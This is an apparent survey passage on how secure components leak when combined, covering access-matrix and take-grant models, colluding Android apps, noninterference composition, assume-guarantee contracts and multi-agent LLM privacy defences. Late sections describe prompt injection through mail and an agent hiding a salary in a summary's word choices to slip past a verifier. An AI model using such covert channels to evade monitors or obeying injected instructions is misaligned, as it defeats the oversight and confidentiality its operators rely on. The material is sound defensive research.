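Their model records permissions in a table called an access matrix. Each row is a subject, meaning a user or program that can act. Each column is an object, such as a file, and each cell lists the subject's rights over that object. Subjects also count as objects, since one program can have rights over another. Here is a matrix for a version of the payroll office in which agents share a file by passing on the right to read it:

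| | Salary file | Payroll agent | Mail agent | Accountant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Payroll agent** | own | | colleague | |
| **Mail agent** | | | | contact |
| **Accountant** | | | | |

The matrix changes only through commands. A command tests whether certain rights are present and, if they are, carries out a fixed list of steps. Each step enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. Suppose the office has two commands:

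- **Lend:** if $x$ owns file $f$ and has "colleague" over $y$, enter "read" for $y$ on $f$.
- **Forward:** if $x$ can read $f$ and has "contact" over $y$, enter "read" for $y$ on $f$.

The payroll agent lends the salary file to the mail agent, which needs it to address the payslips. The mail agent then forwards the file to the outside accountant, as it does with other documents:

$$\text{Lend}(\text{payroll}, \text{mail}, \text{salaries}), \quad \text{Forward}(\text{mail}, \text{accountant}, \text{salaries}).$$

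The accountant now has permission to read the salary file. Both agents followed the rules, and neither could have given the accountant this permission alone. The payroll agent has no outside contacts, and the mail agent could not read the file until the payroll agent shared its access.

In the 1976 paper, a command leaks a right if it enters that right into a cell that did not already contain it, and a starting matrix is safe for a right if no sequence of commands leaks it. By this definition, lending the file to the mail agent is already a leak. Harrison and colleagues point out that many leaks are intended, so they suggest a more useful test for an owner about to share something. The owner enters the new right in the matrix, removes every subject they trust, including themselves, and checks whether the right can spread further.

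Whether the office passes the check depends on whom the owner trusts. If the payroll agent's reviewer trusts the mail agent and so leaves it out of the check, the office passes, because the only route to the accountant goes through the mail agent.

### What no algorithm can decide

The impossibility proof uses Turing machines, simple mathematical models of a computer that read and write symbols on a tape, one cell at a time, following a fixed table of moves. Harrison and colleagues represent each cell by a subject that owns the subject for the next cell. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell and, if the machine is reading that cell, the machine's state.

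Each move of the machine becomes a command that deletes the old symbol and state and enters the new ones. When the machine runs out of tape, a command creates another subject. The right that stands for the machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will reach its final state, so none can determine, for every matrix and set of commands, whether a right can leak.

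Particular systems can still be proved safe. The office above is easy to check because its matrix has three rows and four columns, and there are four kinds of right, so it can hold at most 48 entries. Neither command deletes or creates anything, so we can apply the commands until no new entries appear, as in computing a closure.

The difficulty comes largely from creating new subjects and objects. Without create commands, an algorithm can always decide safety, but Harrison and colleagues show that the problem is complete for polynomial space, which probably means that the worst cases take exponential time. Safety remains undecidable in monotone systems, which forbid deletion but allow creation, according to Purdue University's lecture slides *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*.

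Spera's model is also monotone, but its closure is easy to compute because its list of capabilities is finite and fixed in advance. An office whose agents can start new agents or create new folders has no fixed list. A designer can restore a fixed list by treating all new folders as a single folder, though this causes some false alarms.

Harrison and colleagues also found a decidable case that allows creation, in which every command performs a single step. A command that creates a subject can't also give it rights, so all new subjects start with no rights and one can stand in for the rest. This limits the length of the shortest leaking sequence, and an algorithm can try every sequence up to that length. Few real systems qualify, because even creating a file and making someone its owner takes two steps.

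Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found a mistake in the proof for this case. The proof assumed that deletions never help produce a leak, but under the 1976 definition, deleting a right and entering it again counts as a leak. They repaired the proof, and the result stands. They also showed that in the general model it is undecidable whether a particular right can ever appear in a particular cell, which is the office's real question.

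### Counting the agents that have to cooperate

Other researchers responded to the impossibility result by fixing a small set of rules in advance. In their take-grant model, arrows between subjects and objects show who has which rights over what, and there are four rules:

- **Take:** if $x$ has "take" over $y$, then $x$ can acquire any right that $y$ has.
- **Grant:** if $x$ has "grant" over $y$, then $x$ can give $y$ any right that $x$ has.
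- **Create:** $x$ can create a new subject or object and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** $x$ can give up rights that it has.

In the take-grant model, an algorithm can decide, in time proportional to the size of the protection graph, whether a subject could ever get a given right, even though subjects can create new subjects without limit. *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) also works out how many subjects have to act for the subject to get the right.

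This example adapts one of Snyder's. The payroll agent can read the salary file, and the mail agent has "grant" over the payroll agent. In this model, a folder can have its own rights, which stand for access to whatever people put in it.

1. The mail agent creates a folder and has "take" and "grant" over it.
2. The mail agent gives the payroll agent "grant" over the folder.
3. The payroll agent grants the folder the right to read the salary file.
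4. The mail agent takes that right from the folder.

Both agents have to act, so the minimum number of conspirators is two. Snyder uses "conspirator" for any subject that applies at least one rule, whatever its intentions, so an agent tricked into acting still counts.

To find the minimum in general, Snyder draws a second graph that contains only the subjects and joins two of them if a right can pass between them without a third subject's help. The minimum is the number of subjects on the shortest path between a subject that can deliver the right to its recipient and one that can obtain it from a holder. In the example, the path runs directly from the mail agent to the payroll agent.

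Snyder also describes graphs that need $n+2$ conspirators for any chosen $n$, so testing groups up to a fixed size can miss a leak here as well. But in this model the designer can calculate how many conspirators are needed without testing any groups. This is easy because a single right travels along a path, whereas a forbidden goal in Spera's model may need several inputs at once.

Snyder separates sharing from theft, in which a subject acquires a right without any original holder granting it. Theft is possible only if the thief can get "take" over a holder. Nobody in the example has "take" over the payroll agent, so the mail agent cannot steal access to the salary file and the payroll agent would have to grant it.

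Information can leak without any change in rights, as in the original payroll office. *Conspiracy and Information Flow in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Bishop, 1996) extends the count to such leaks by working out how many actors are necessary and sufficient to share information. Investigators can use the result to narrow down who could have taken part in a theft.

### Phone apps that leak together

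Android isolates apps from one another and gives each one only certain permissions, but apps can send each other messages. An app that can read the phone's location can pass it to an app that can't, which can then send it to an outside server.

Bosu, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Collusive Data Leak and More*, searched for such pairs among 110,150 apps, of which 100,206 were popular apps from Google Play and the rest were malware. Their tool, DIALDroid, traced through each app's code whether private data could end up in an outgoing message, and whether data from an incoming message could leave the app. It then matched senders with receivers. It flagged these pairs among the Google Play apps:

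| What the receiving app could do | Sender apps | Flagged pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Get data it had no permission to read, and pass it on | 33 | 16,712 |
| Get data it had no permission to read, without passing it on | 62 | 1,032,321 |
| Pass on data that it also had permission to read | 21 | 6,783 |

These are possible leaks, and a pair can leak only if someone installs both apps on the same phone. The tool also counted data as passed on when it went to the phone's log or an app's stored preferences, which made up about 97 percent of the destinations across the full dataset. When the team counted only network connections and text messages, the 16,712 pairs fell to 325, and the 6,783 fell to 19.

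Some of the flagged pairs could not leak. The team read the code of ten pairs picked at random. In five, the receiving app declared that it accepted a type of data its code could not handle, so it would ignore the message or crash. With only ten pairs, the true share of such false alarms could be anywhere from about a fifth to four-fifths. The tool had done better on small test apps, where it found 22 of 24 leaks and raised no false alarms.

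Bosu and colleagues describe one pair of apps in detail, a flight app for paraglider pilots and a texting app. The flight app puts the user's location in a message, and the texting app, which has no permission to read the location, can send it to a phone number. This could easily be a feature, since a pilot may want to text someone their position. The researchers say they could not infer whether developers intended such flows.

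The million pairs in the middle row come from only 62 sending apps, which addressed their messages to any app that could handle a certain kind of request instead of naming a recipient. One app that gives Muslim prayer times could reach 1,540 others this way. If these 62 apps named their recipients or checked their permissions, most of the flagged pairs would disappear. So a failure that appears only when components are combined can be easy to fix within a single component.

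Analyzing data flows also produces fewer warnings than adding up permissions, about a quarter as many in a test on 197 real pairs of communicating apps (Elish, Cai and colleagues, 2020, *Identifying Mobile Inter-App Communication Risks*). Two apps may together hold a dangerous set of permissions without ever exchanging private data.

Reardon, Feal and colleagues (2019), in *50 Ways to Leak Your Data*, ran more than 88,000 apps and recorded what they sent over the network. They found that code libraries from two companies, Baidu and Salmonads, used the phone's memory card to pass data between apps. An app with permission to read the phone's unique identifier saved it on the card, and apps without that permission read it there. The team observed 13 apps doing this and found 159 that could. Thirteen is a lower bound, because a test run may not trigger the behavior, and 159 is an upper bound,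 because an app may never run the code.

A more recent case involved Meta and the Russian company Yandex. Both had tracking scripts on many websites, which recognized a visitor only by a cookie. They also had phone apps that knew who the user was. *Bridges to Self*, by Vlummens, Girish and colleagues, shows that the scripts and apps communicated through a connection inside the phone. This linked people's browsing to their identities, even if they used private browsing or cleared their cookies. Both companies stopped after researchers exposed the practice, according to Schneier on Security's *New Way to Covertly Track Android Users* (2025).

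An app can also expose data to another app that does not exist yet. In *Content for Everyone*, Lenk, Lange and Kinder (2026) examined 321,340 apps and found 380 that protected a shared data store with a permission that Android grants to any app that requests it, without alerting the user. They confirmed leaks in 302 of these apps using a purpose-built attack app and code analysis. These findings establish what a malicious app could read, but not how often malicious apps read such data.

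### Separation of duty

Organizations often use separation of duty, under which nobody may perform both halves of a sensitive act. For example, one clerk prepares a payment and a different clerk must approve it. Formally, $y$ may approve a payment prepared by $x$ only if $x \neq y$. Even a clerk with permission to prepare and approve payments can't make one alone, so fraud takes at least two people.

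This rule depends on who acts. Many permission systems have no such rules, and an action is allowed whenever the system is in the right state and somebody with the necessary permission takes it. Let $\mathrm{Reach}(C)$ be the set of states that coalition $C$ can bring about, and let $a_C$ be a single agent with all the permissions of its members. Then

$$\mathrm{Reach}(C) = \mathrm{Reach}(\{a_C\}).$$

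A single agent with all of a coalition's permissions can copy any sequence of actions the coalition takes. The coalition can also copy any sequence the single agent takes, because at each step some member has the permission needed for the next action. Sahoo and Shenk (2026) state this equivalence for AI agents in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*. They note that separation of duty breaks it, so distributing permissions among agents can be protective, though it doesn't make every coalition safe.

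Separation of duty gives this protection when the second party makes its own decision and can refuse. The original payroll office divided permissions, but that was not enough, because the mail agent attached whatever was in the folder and the second step followed automatically from the first.

Separating permissions also stops working when the parties pool their authority. If one clerk gives another their password, one person can do both jobs while the records list two people. Taylor (2017) describes a version of this on Android. Developers build the same third-party library into many apps, and the library can use the permissions of each app that contains it. On a phone with several of these apps, the library has all their permissions combined, though no app has exceeded its own.

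Two AI agents with separate accounts may run on the same model or read the same malicious document. Suppose each agent approves one bad request in a hundred. If their errors are independent, both approve the same bad request only once in ten thousand, but if the same document fools both, the rate stays close to one in a hundred.

### Approving agents one at a time

When the rules do not depend on who acts, dividing an office's permissions among several agents makes no new outcome possible, but it does make the danger easier to overlook. A reviewer would probably object to one agent that could both read the salary file and contact the accountant. If one agent can read the file and another can contact the accountant, the same reviewer may approve both. The approval process is at fault because it examines each agent separately, while the risk depends on what all the agents can do together.

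An approval can also go out of date without any change to the agent it covers. Suppose the firm approves the payroll agent while the mail agent has no outside contacts, then later adds the accountant to the mail agent's contacts. The salary file is now exposed. To catch this, the firm would have to repeat the check for the whole office whenever any agent gains a permission.

Repeating it need not take much computing. In the study by Bosu and colleagues, analyzing the 110,150 apps individually took about 6,340 hours, while matching senders with receivers across the whole collection took 82 minutes. An app store or a firm could keep a record of what each component can receive and pass on, and repeat only the matching when something changes. But the matching covers only the channels in the record. DIALDroid traced messages between apps, so it would have missed the identifiers that Baidu's and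 Salmonads' libraries left on the memory card.

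## Secure systems that leak when connected, and contracts that prevent it

In the 1980s, computer security researchers defined security by what an outsider can observe. This approach counts a leak however the information gets out, so it doesn't require listing the channels first, as tracing messages between components does. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer published the best-known definition, noninterference, in 1982. It requires that secret inputs do not affect what an outsider can observe. Later in the decade, Daryl McCullough showed that two systems can each have a property of this kind while the system formed by connecting them lacks it.

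### Noninterference with two users

Suppose a system takes confidential inputs from some users and public inputs from others, and outsiders see only its public outputs. Write $x$ for a sequence of inputs, $\mathrm{purge}(x)$ for the same sequence without the confidential ones, and $\mathrm{pub}(x)$ for the resulting public outputs. The system has noninterference if

$$\mathrm{pub}(x) = \mathrm{pub}(\mathrm{purge}(x)) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

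UC Davis' *Lecture 12, April 24* (2026) applies the definition to a machine with two users, Heidi and Lucy, and two stored bits. Heidi's work is confidential, and Lucy can see only the second bit. The command xor1 flips both bits, and xor0 leaves both unchanged. Lucy's bit starts at 1. If Heidi enters xor0, Lucy enters xor1 and Heidi then enters xor1, Lucy's bit ends at 1. Without Heidi's commands, it would end at 0. Lucy can therefore tell that Heidi did something, so the machine lacks noninterference. If each user's commands changed only that user's own bit, Lucy's bit would end at 0 whatever Heidi did.

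This definition works only for deterministic systems, in which the inputs determine the outputs. When programs run side by side, the outcome can also depend on timing or chance, and language models usually pick their words partly at random. McCullough proposed generalized noninterference for such systems. As Zakinthinos and Lee (1997) explain in *A General Theory of Security Properties*, it requires roughly that if confidential inputs are inserted into or deleted from any possible run, changing only the confidential outputs can make the run valid again. The public events are the same in both runs, so an outsider cannot tell which confidential inputs occurred.

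Two outputs that are each harmless in this way can together reveal a secret. Let $s$ be 1 if layoffs are coming and 0 if not, and let $r$ be the result of a coin toss that both office agents can see. The payroll agent publishes $s \oplus r$, which is 1 when $s$ and $r$ differ and 0 when they match. The mail agent publishes $r$.

| Layoffs ($s$) | Coin ($r$) | Payroll agent publishes | Mail agent publishes |
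|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Whether or not layoffs are coming, each agent publishes 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so even unlimited testing of either agent alone would find no leak. But the two published bits differ exactly when layoffs are coming. If each agent tossed its own coin instead of sharing one, the two bits together would reveal nothing about layoffs.

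### McCullough's construction

McCullough's example, from 1987 and 1988, does not require a shared coin. The version here follows *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), a report for the US Air Force that McCullough helped write.

System A receives and sends confidential messages. At some unpredictable moment it sends the public signal "stop". It then publishes "odd" or "even", depending on how many confidential messages it had received and sent by then. System B does the same, except that it receives "stop" instead of sending it.

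Neither system alone reveals anything about its confidential inputs. If A received one more message than an outsider supposes, it may also have sent one more, which would leave the total odd or even as before. Brackin and colleagues state the result for a closely related condition. Both systems also meet generalized noninterference, because an extra confidential output can always offset an extra confidential input.

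When the two systems are connected, each sends its confidential messages to the other, and A sends its "stop" to B. Confidential messages can still arrive from outside.

| Event | A's count | B's count |
|---|---|---|
| A confidential message reaches A from outside | 1 | 0 |
| A sends B a confidential message | 2 | 1 |
| B sends A a confidential message | 3 | 2 |
| A sends "stop" | publishes "odd" | publishes "even" |

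Every message between the systems adds one to both counts. If nothing arrives from outside, the counts are equal and both systems publish the same word. An outsider who sees "odd" from one and "even" from the other therefore knows that at least one confidential message came in.

Before the systems were connected, an extra output could mask an extra input in each one. Now A's extra output is also an extra input to B, so it changes B's count too. The connection removes the runs that kept the outsider uncertain, which is another example of the comparison gap.

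This leak is small, but connecting two systems can create a leak even when neither leaks at all by itself. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) shows this with another of McCullough's examples. Each system answers every confidential message it gets. When it receives the command "cancel" and no message is waiting for an answer, it publishes "nothing to cancel" half the time. If the systems answer fast enough, no message is ever waiting, and a spy with confidential access cannot affect what either system publishes.

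McLean then connects them in a loop, so that each system's answer is the other's next message. A single confidential message now circulates forever, and one system is always busy with it. Both systems publish "nothing to cancel" a quarter of the time if the spy has sent nothing, and never if the spy has sent a message. The spy could send nothing through either system alone, but McLean calculates that the loop lets the spy send about 0.17 bits per signal (the probabilities in the paper give 0.16).

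### Which versions survive connection

McLean traced the failure to feedback. Combining systems preserves generalized noninterference when they run side by side without communicating, or when output passes only one way, from one system to the next. The property can fail when messages go both ways. In *The composability of non-interference*, Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) also proved that noninterference composes without feedback, and they gave a way to connect systems with feedback that preserves it.

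McLean's explanation applies to a family of security properties. Each requires that, for any two possible runs, there is a third that takes its public events from one and some or all of its confidential events from the other. When two systems feed back into each other, this third run has to fit both systems in both directions at every step, and often no such run exists.

Several related properties survive even with feedback:

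| Property | What it requires | One-way chain | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized noninterference | Changes to confidential outputs can make up for any change in confidential inputs | survives | can fail |
| Noninference | Deleting every confidential event from a run leaves a possible run | survives | survives |
| Separability | Any confidential history can accompany any public one | survives | survives |
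| Restrictiveness | Confidential inputs change nothing that affects later public behavior | survives | survives |

McCullough's own repair is restrictiveness, which *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) presents as a property that systems keep when they are connected. A restrictive system responds to a public input in the same way whether or not a confidential input came just before. System B fails this test because a confidential message arriving immediately before "stop" changes B's count, and there is no time to send another message that would hide the change. For the deterministic machines that Goguen and Meseguer considered, restrictiveness is the same as noninterference, so the difficulty arises only when systems are not deterministic.

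Because restrictiveness is a stronger requirement, it rejects B even for uses in which B would never leak. The designer has to divide everything the system stores into confidential and public parts, and the system must accept every input at any moment. An agent that turns messages away when it is busy does not meet the definition, though it may be secure. The standard version describes systems that exchange messages, so Brackin and colleagues developed a separate version for systems that share stored data, as the office agents do with their folder.

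Separability is simpler but forbids public events from influencing confidential ones. A firm that kept a confidential log of its outgoing email would violate separability, although outsiders learn nothing from the log. Zakinthinos and Lee therefore define a "perfect security property" that allows such logs. They prove that this property composes and that any weaker property leaks some confidential information.

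These properties depend only on which runs are possible, not on how likely they are. Suppose the newsletter goes out on Monday 99 percent of the time when layoffs are coming and 50 percent of the time otherwise. Both days are possible in either case, so a system could have any of these properties and still give outsiders good evidence about layoffs.

*On the Composition of Secure Systems* (Mantel, 2002) derives many of the known results from a single lemma about merging the runs of two components. It also presents a composable property weaker than one that earlier work had described as the weakest of its type. Its most practical result is that a program that handles only confidential events, or only public ones, has most of these properties automatically. In the office, a payroll agent that does nothing outsiders can see would therefore need little verification, while a mail agent that reads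 confidential files and writes to outsiders would need a lot.

### Contracts between components

Many of a firm's requirements are simpler than noninterference. "No outgoing email contains salary data" is a formal safety property, which each run satisfies or violates on its own. Designers can prove such properties with assume-guarantee contracts, which specify how a component will behave if its surroundings meet stated conditions. Cliff Jones gave a proof rule of this kind in 1983 for programs that share memory.

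*A Logical View of Composition* gives a simple version of the rule for two components. One satisfies "if $M_2$, then $M_1$", the other satisfies "if $M_1$, then $M_2$", and we conclude that both $M_1$ and $M_2$ hold when the components run together. As stated, the argument is circular, because $M_1$ and $M_2$ could both fail without violating either condition. Abadi and Lamport explain in *Composing Specifications* that this problem is hard to avoid because each component has to meet its guarantee only if its environment behaves correctly, and that environment includes all the other components.

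Their later paper, *Conjoining Specifications*, avoids the circular reasoning by requiring each guarantee to hold at least one step longer than the assumption it depends on. A plain "if the assumption holds, then the guarantee holds" is too weak when applied to a whole run. Suppose the mail agent emails out the salaries on Monday and the payroll agent puts salary data in the folder on Tuesday. The mail agent broke its guarantee first, but it still satisfies the plain contract because its assumption, that the folder contains no salary data, became false on Tuesday.

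Here is a version of the office in which the rule works. The mail agent files incoming mail in the shared folder, and the payroll agent reads it there. A message from a stranger might contain instructions that trick the payroll agent into saving salaries in the folder, so the mail agent files only mail from approved senders. The payroll agent maintains the list of approved senders, also in the folder. The contracts are:

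- **Payroll agent:** as long as all filed mail has come from approved senders, I write only a correct list and documents without salary data.
- **Mail agent:** as long as the payroll agent has written nothing else, I file mail only from approved senders and send out nothing with salary data.

Let $P_n$ mean that the payroll agent has kept its promise through step $n$, and $Q_n$ that the mail agent has. The contracts then become

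$$Q_n \Rightarrow P_{n+1} \qquad \text{and} \qquad P_n \Rightarrow Q_{n+1}.$$

The folder starts with only a correct list, and neither agent has acted yet, so $P_0$ and $Q_0$ are both true. $Q_0$ implies $P_1$, and $P_0$ implies $Q_1$. These in turn imply $P_2$ and $Q_2$, and so on for every later step. To leak salary data, one agent would have to break its promise when the other had kept its own until then, and the contracts rule that out. The starting step is needed because the implications alone would also hold in an office where both agents had misbehaved from the beginning.

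In the original payroll office, the agents have different contracts. The payroll agent guarantees that it never contacts anyone outside the firm. The mail agent guarantees that it sends out no salary data, provided nobody puts any in the folder. Both agents keep these contracts on the day of the leak. But the payroll agent's guarantee doesn't cover what it puts in the folder, so it does not imply the mail agent's assumption.

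Writing out the contracts would reveal the gap before any data leaked, because the proof cannot continue past that assumption. The firm could then require the payroll agent to keep salary data out of the folder, or the mail agent to check its attachments. If it does neither, somebody else has to enforce the assumption across the whole office. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) develops a general theory of such contracts and applies it to the requirements for a parking garage and the timing of software in cars.

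The method has limits even for conventional software. The rule combines contracts but doesn't show that any component satisfies its own. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) showed that several such rules are incomplete, meaning that they alone cannot prove every true property of a system. Lamport also became skeptical, and titled a later paper *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder*.

Contracts of this kind also can't establish noninterference directly, because Abadi and Lamport's principle covers only properties of individual runs, as McLean points out. A designer can sometimes get around this by guaranteeing something stricter about each run. For example, "the newsletter always goes out on Monday" is an ordinary safety property, and if it holds, no one can learn anything about layoffs from the day it goes out.

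### Bounded agents and safety records

In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2026) argue that AI developers should build systems around such interfaces. They define a bounded agent as one with limited information, computing power, authority or means of acting. A developer would divide the work among bounded agents and control what passes between them, instead of giving one model every capability.

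The main example combines private data, untrusted text and outside communication. One agent summarizes the private data under a restrictive contract, another reads untrusted text in isolation, and a third sends out only approved content. A verifier checks whatever passes between them. A malicious web page could then cause a leak only if the controls on these transfers also failed.

This position paper reports no experiments. Hyland and colleagues acknowledge the goal gap, which means that the whole system may lack the property the developer wants even if every component keeps its contract. They therefore call for theorems that identify when local guarantees survive delegation and other ways of combining agents. Without such theorems, they say, dividing a system into modules is only a rule of thumb. They also warn that a verifier adds little if it has the same blind spots as the agent it checks.

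*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) proposes a way to track safety evidence as developers combine models, data and tools. Each piece of evidence becomes a machine-readable record of the property tested, the result, the conditions and the location of the logs. Rules then calculate records for the combined system. In a case study of a system that retrieves documents and writes answers from them, a prototype automatically blocked deployments that broke a preset policy.

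The value of such records depends on whether the rules are sound. Models that vote can be less robust as a group than any of them is alone. Suppose three models face ten attacks. All three answer correctly on four, and on each of the other six only one model does, with each model correct on two of the six. Every model then scores 6 out of 10, but the majority is right on only 4. Zhao suggests that a conservative rule for models that vote might be to give the group the lowest robustness score among its members. Under that rule the group here would score 6, which overstates its robustness even if a system calculates and stores the score without error.

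Another option is to enforce a condition while the agents run instead of proving in advance that they will meet it. Zhang and colleagues' monitor and the shrinking permissions in *ChainCaps* both do this. In contract terms, the control must provide the guarantee that the agents lack. Both controls reduced failures substantially but did not eliminate them, so the conditions they enforce hold only most of the time.

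### Restricting one model for many users

*Capability-Gated Language Models* (Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata, 2026) places restrictions inside the model. One model serves many users, and each user gets a setting that turns down parts of the model to suppress a subject such as biology or chemistry. The team tested two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and SmolLM2-1.7B. Qwen had 84 adjustable parts with ten levels each, giving $10^{84}$ possible settings.

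When two restrictions apply to one user, each part of the model runs at the lower of the two levels. Vanagas and colleagues prove that a subject suppressed by one restriction stays suppressed when another is added, assuming that turning parts down never makes the model more accurate. The assumption failed in 383 of 2,016 measurements, where turning down a single part raised accuracy by up to 4.3 percentage points. When the team combined restrictions and tested them on held-out questions, accuracy never rose by more than 2.4 points, and none of the increases was statistically significant.

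The restrictions were weak, despite the claim in the paper's title that "security composes". On the held-back questions, full-strength Qwen scored about 40 points above chance on hazardous biology. The biology restriction lowered its score by 3.8 points, and adding the chemistry restriction brought the reduction to 6.8. The second restriction did not undo the first, but the model retained most of the knowledge it was supposed to withhold. The cybersecurity restriction had no measurable effect on Qwen's cybersecurity score, and SmolLM2's chemistry restriction raised its chemistry score.

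A separate check is needed for users who pool their answers. A user can pass a question to someone with fewer restrictions, so the group can do at least as well on each subject as its best member. Vanagas and colleagues propose testing the model with each part set to the highest level that any member has. For Qwen's biology and cybersecurity restrictions, which turned down different parts of the model, this is the unrestricted model. They prove that this is the lowest setting that covers every member, but not that it is an upper limit on what the group can do. Users can also feed one answer into the next question, which a test of single answers would not cover.

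Usefulness does not compose. Suppose a model prefers the right answer to a question by a margin of 1, and each of two restrictions reduces that margin by 0.6. With either restriction alone, the margin is 0.4 and the model still answers correctly, but with both it is −0.2 and the model answers incorrectly. If every question is like this, two restrictions that each leave accuracy unchanged together eliminate every correct answer, so the individual losses set no general limit on the combined loss. In SmolLM2, no single restriction changed accuracy on unrelated subjects, such as philosophy and history, by more than 1.6 points, but all three together reduced it by about 17 points.

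Vanagas and colleagues report results averaged over a fixed set of questions. They leave open whether these results can be extended to a worst-case guarantee like differential privacy, which limits what answers can reveal about any one person.

### When agents communicate in ordinary language

To prove noninterference or write a contract, someone has to specify which events can pass between components and which of those are acceptable. This is feasible for a machine with two commands, but language-model agents often exchange free text, and nobody can list every message they might send. A contract that forbids salary data in a summary is also hard to enforce, because an agent can hide the data in the summary. Hyland and colleagues acknowledge this risk with the example of a planning agent that smuggles instructions through a search query.

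An agent could hide a salary in the word choices of an innocent-looking summary. Suppose the text has 20 places where either of two synonyms would sound natural. An agent that chose between them according to a code could send 20 bits, which can distinguish about a million values. That is enough to encode one salary to the nearest dollar, up to roughly a million dollars, and a verifier that looks for numbers would not detect it.

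Contracts also miss dependencies that nobody thought to include. A contract about the contents of the shared folder does not cover the names of the files or when they appear. Noninterference proofs have a similar weakness in practice, because they cover only the events in the model of the system.

Designers can replace the agent's free-text summary with a form that has a few fixed options. If there are $k$ possible messages and an agent sends $n$ of them, their contents can carry at most $n \log_2 k$ bits. With eight options and one message per working day, that is 3 bits a day, so an agent would need seven working days to send a salary that it could have hidden in one summary. This limit holds however clever the agent is and whether or not anyone understands its code.

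Narrow interfaces therefore slow leaks, but prevent them completely only if the confidential data doesn't affect which message is sent or when. The firm could arrange this by having a program without access to the salaries choose the message and send it at a fixed hour. But then the mail agent could no longer answer the accountant's questions about a particular payslip.

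## Harmless answers that together reveal a private fact

An outsider may collect many answers, from one agent or several, and work out a private fact that none of them contains, even if the agents' owners have checked that each answer is harmless. Publishers of medical data faced this problem well before language models existed.

### Two anonymous tables

Hospitals that publish patient records for research remove the names, but a neighbor may still recognize someone by age and postcode. One common protection is k-anonymity, which requires every record in a table to share its age, postcode and other identifying details with at least $k-1$ other records. Publishers usually achieve this by replacing exact values with ranges.

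Suppose two hospitals each publish a 4-anonymous table. Dana is 37 and lives in postcode 4127. Four records in each table could be Dana's:

| Hospital A (ages 30–39, postcodes 4100–4199) | Hospital B (ages 35–44, postcodes 4000–4999) |
|---|---|
| asthma | migraine |
| diabetes | asthma |
| flu | ulcer |
| hepatitis | anemia |

Dana's neighbor knows that Dana went to both hospitals about the same illness. Either table alone leaves four possible diagnoses, but only asthma is in both groups, so the neighbor learns that Dana has asthma.

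Both tables are still 4-anonymous, but that standard protects Dana only if the reader has no other information about Dana's illness, and the other hospital's table provides some. If the other three patients in each group have different illnesses drawn at random from 99 alternatives, Dana's illness is the only one that appears in both groups about 91 percent of the time. With nine alternatives, the figure is about 24 percent.

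These two tables even meet a stricter standard, which requires several different illnesses in every group. *Flaws of syntactic privacy definitions* cites experiments from 2008 showing that such disclosures are plausible in practice. The same problem arises when one publisher releases two anonymized versions of the same data, or updates a table over time.

Matching records like this used to take some skill and patience. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) reports that agents built on language models can now reconstruct identities by combining weak cues, none of which identifies anyone alone, with other available information. Safeguards reduced the risk but could also make the agents less useful for legitimate work.

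### Agents with separate tables

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested whether agents can prevent such leaks. They gave each agent a separate table, none of which contained the sensitive fact. In one example, the first agent's table matches customer numbers to names, the second lists what each customer bought, and the third lists insurance claims. Someone who questions all three agents can work out that John has no diagnosed heart condition but bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, so he may be worried about his heart.

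The team used 119 scenarios, balanced between harmful inferences like this one and benign inferences that also required several agents' answers. The benign ones matter because an agent could avoid every leak by refusing every question. The questioner was always Qwen3-32B, and the answering agents ran on Qwen3-32B, Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.

With plain reasoning, each agent thought step by step but knew only its own table. In the other setups, agents also had a list of sensitive combinations and the questioner's earlier queries. Some also estimated what the questioner already knew and wanted. In another setup, the agents pooled their histories with the questioner and voted on each answer, and a single vote was enough to block it. In a control, one agent voted several times. Each cell below gives the percentage of harmful inferences blocked, then the percentage of benign inferences completed.

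| Method | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| List and query history | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Estimating the questioner's aims | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| One agent voting repeatedly | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
| Agents voting on shared history | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

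Plain reasoning may not have prevented any harmful inferences with Qwen3-32B or Gemini. Patil and colleagues count an inference as blocked whenever the questioner fails to reach it, for whatever reason. The questioner succeeded in 68.9 percent of harmful scenarios and the same share of benign ones when Qwen3-32B answered, and in 65.9 percent of each when Gemini did. Because harmful inferences failed no more often than benign ones, the "blocked" cases could all be ordinary mistakes.

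GPT-5 blocked 92 percent when given the list and the query history. This information hardly helped the other two models until the researchers also told them to consider the questioner's aims, and then they refused more benign requests as well.

Patil and colleagues conclude that voting on shared history gives the best balance. Judged by the average of the two percentages, it does on Gemini, but one agent voting repeatedly scores slightly higher on Qwen3-32B (78.7 against 78.4), and the list and query history score higher on GPT-5 (78.0 against 77.2). Even the best setup both blocked the harmful inference and allowed the matching benign one in only 61.8 percent of paired scenarios.

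The more successful defenses also required someone to list the sensitive combinations in advance. The experiment measures how well agents apply such a list, and a real firm's list would have gaps.

### What the questioner knew

The questioner began each scenario with a correct plan for which agents to ask and what to ask them. In one scenario, the questioner had to find out who took company-funded flights to Honolulu, and the plan was to get the employee numbers for those flights, then the payment records, then the names, then the approvals. A real questioner would have to work out that these were the four tables to combine.

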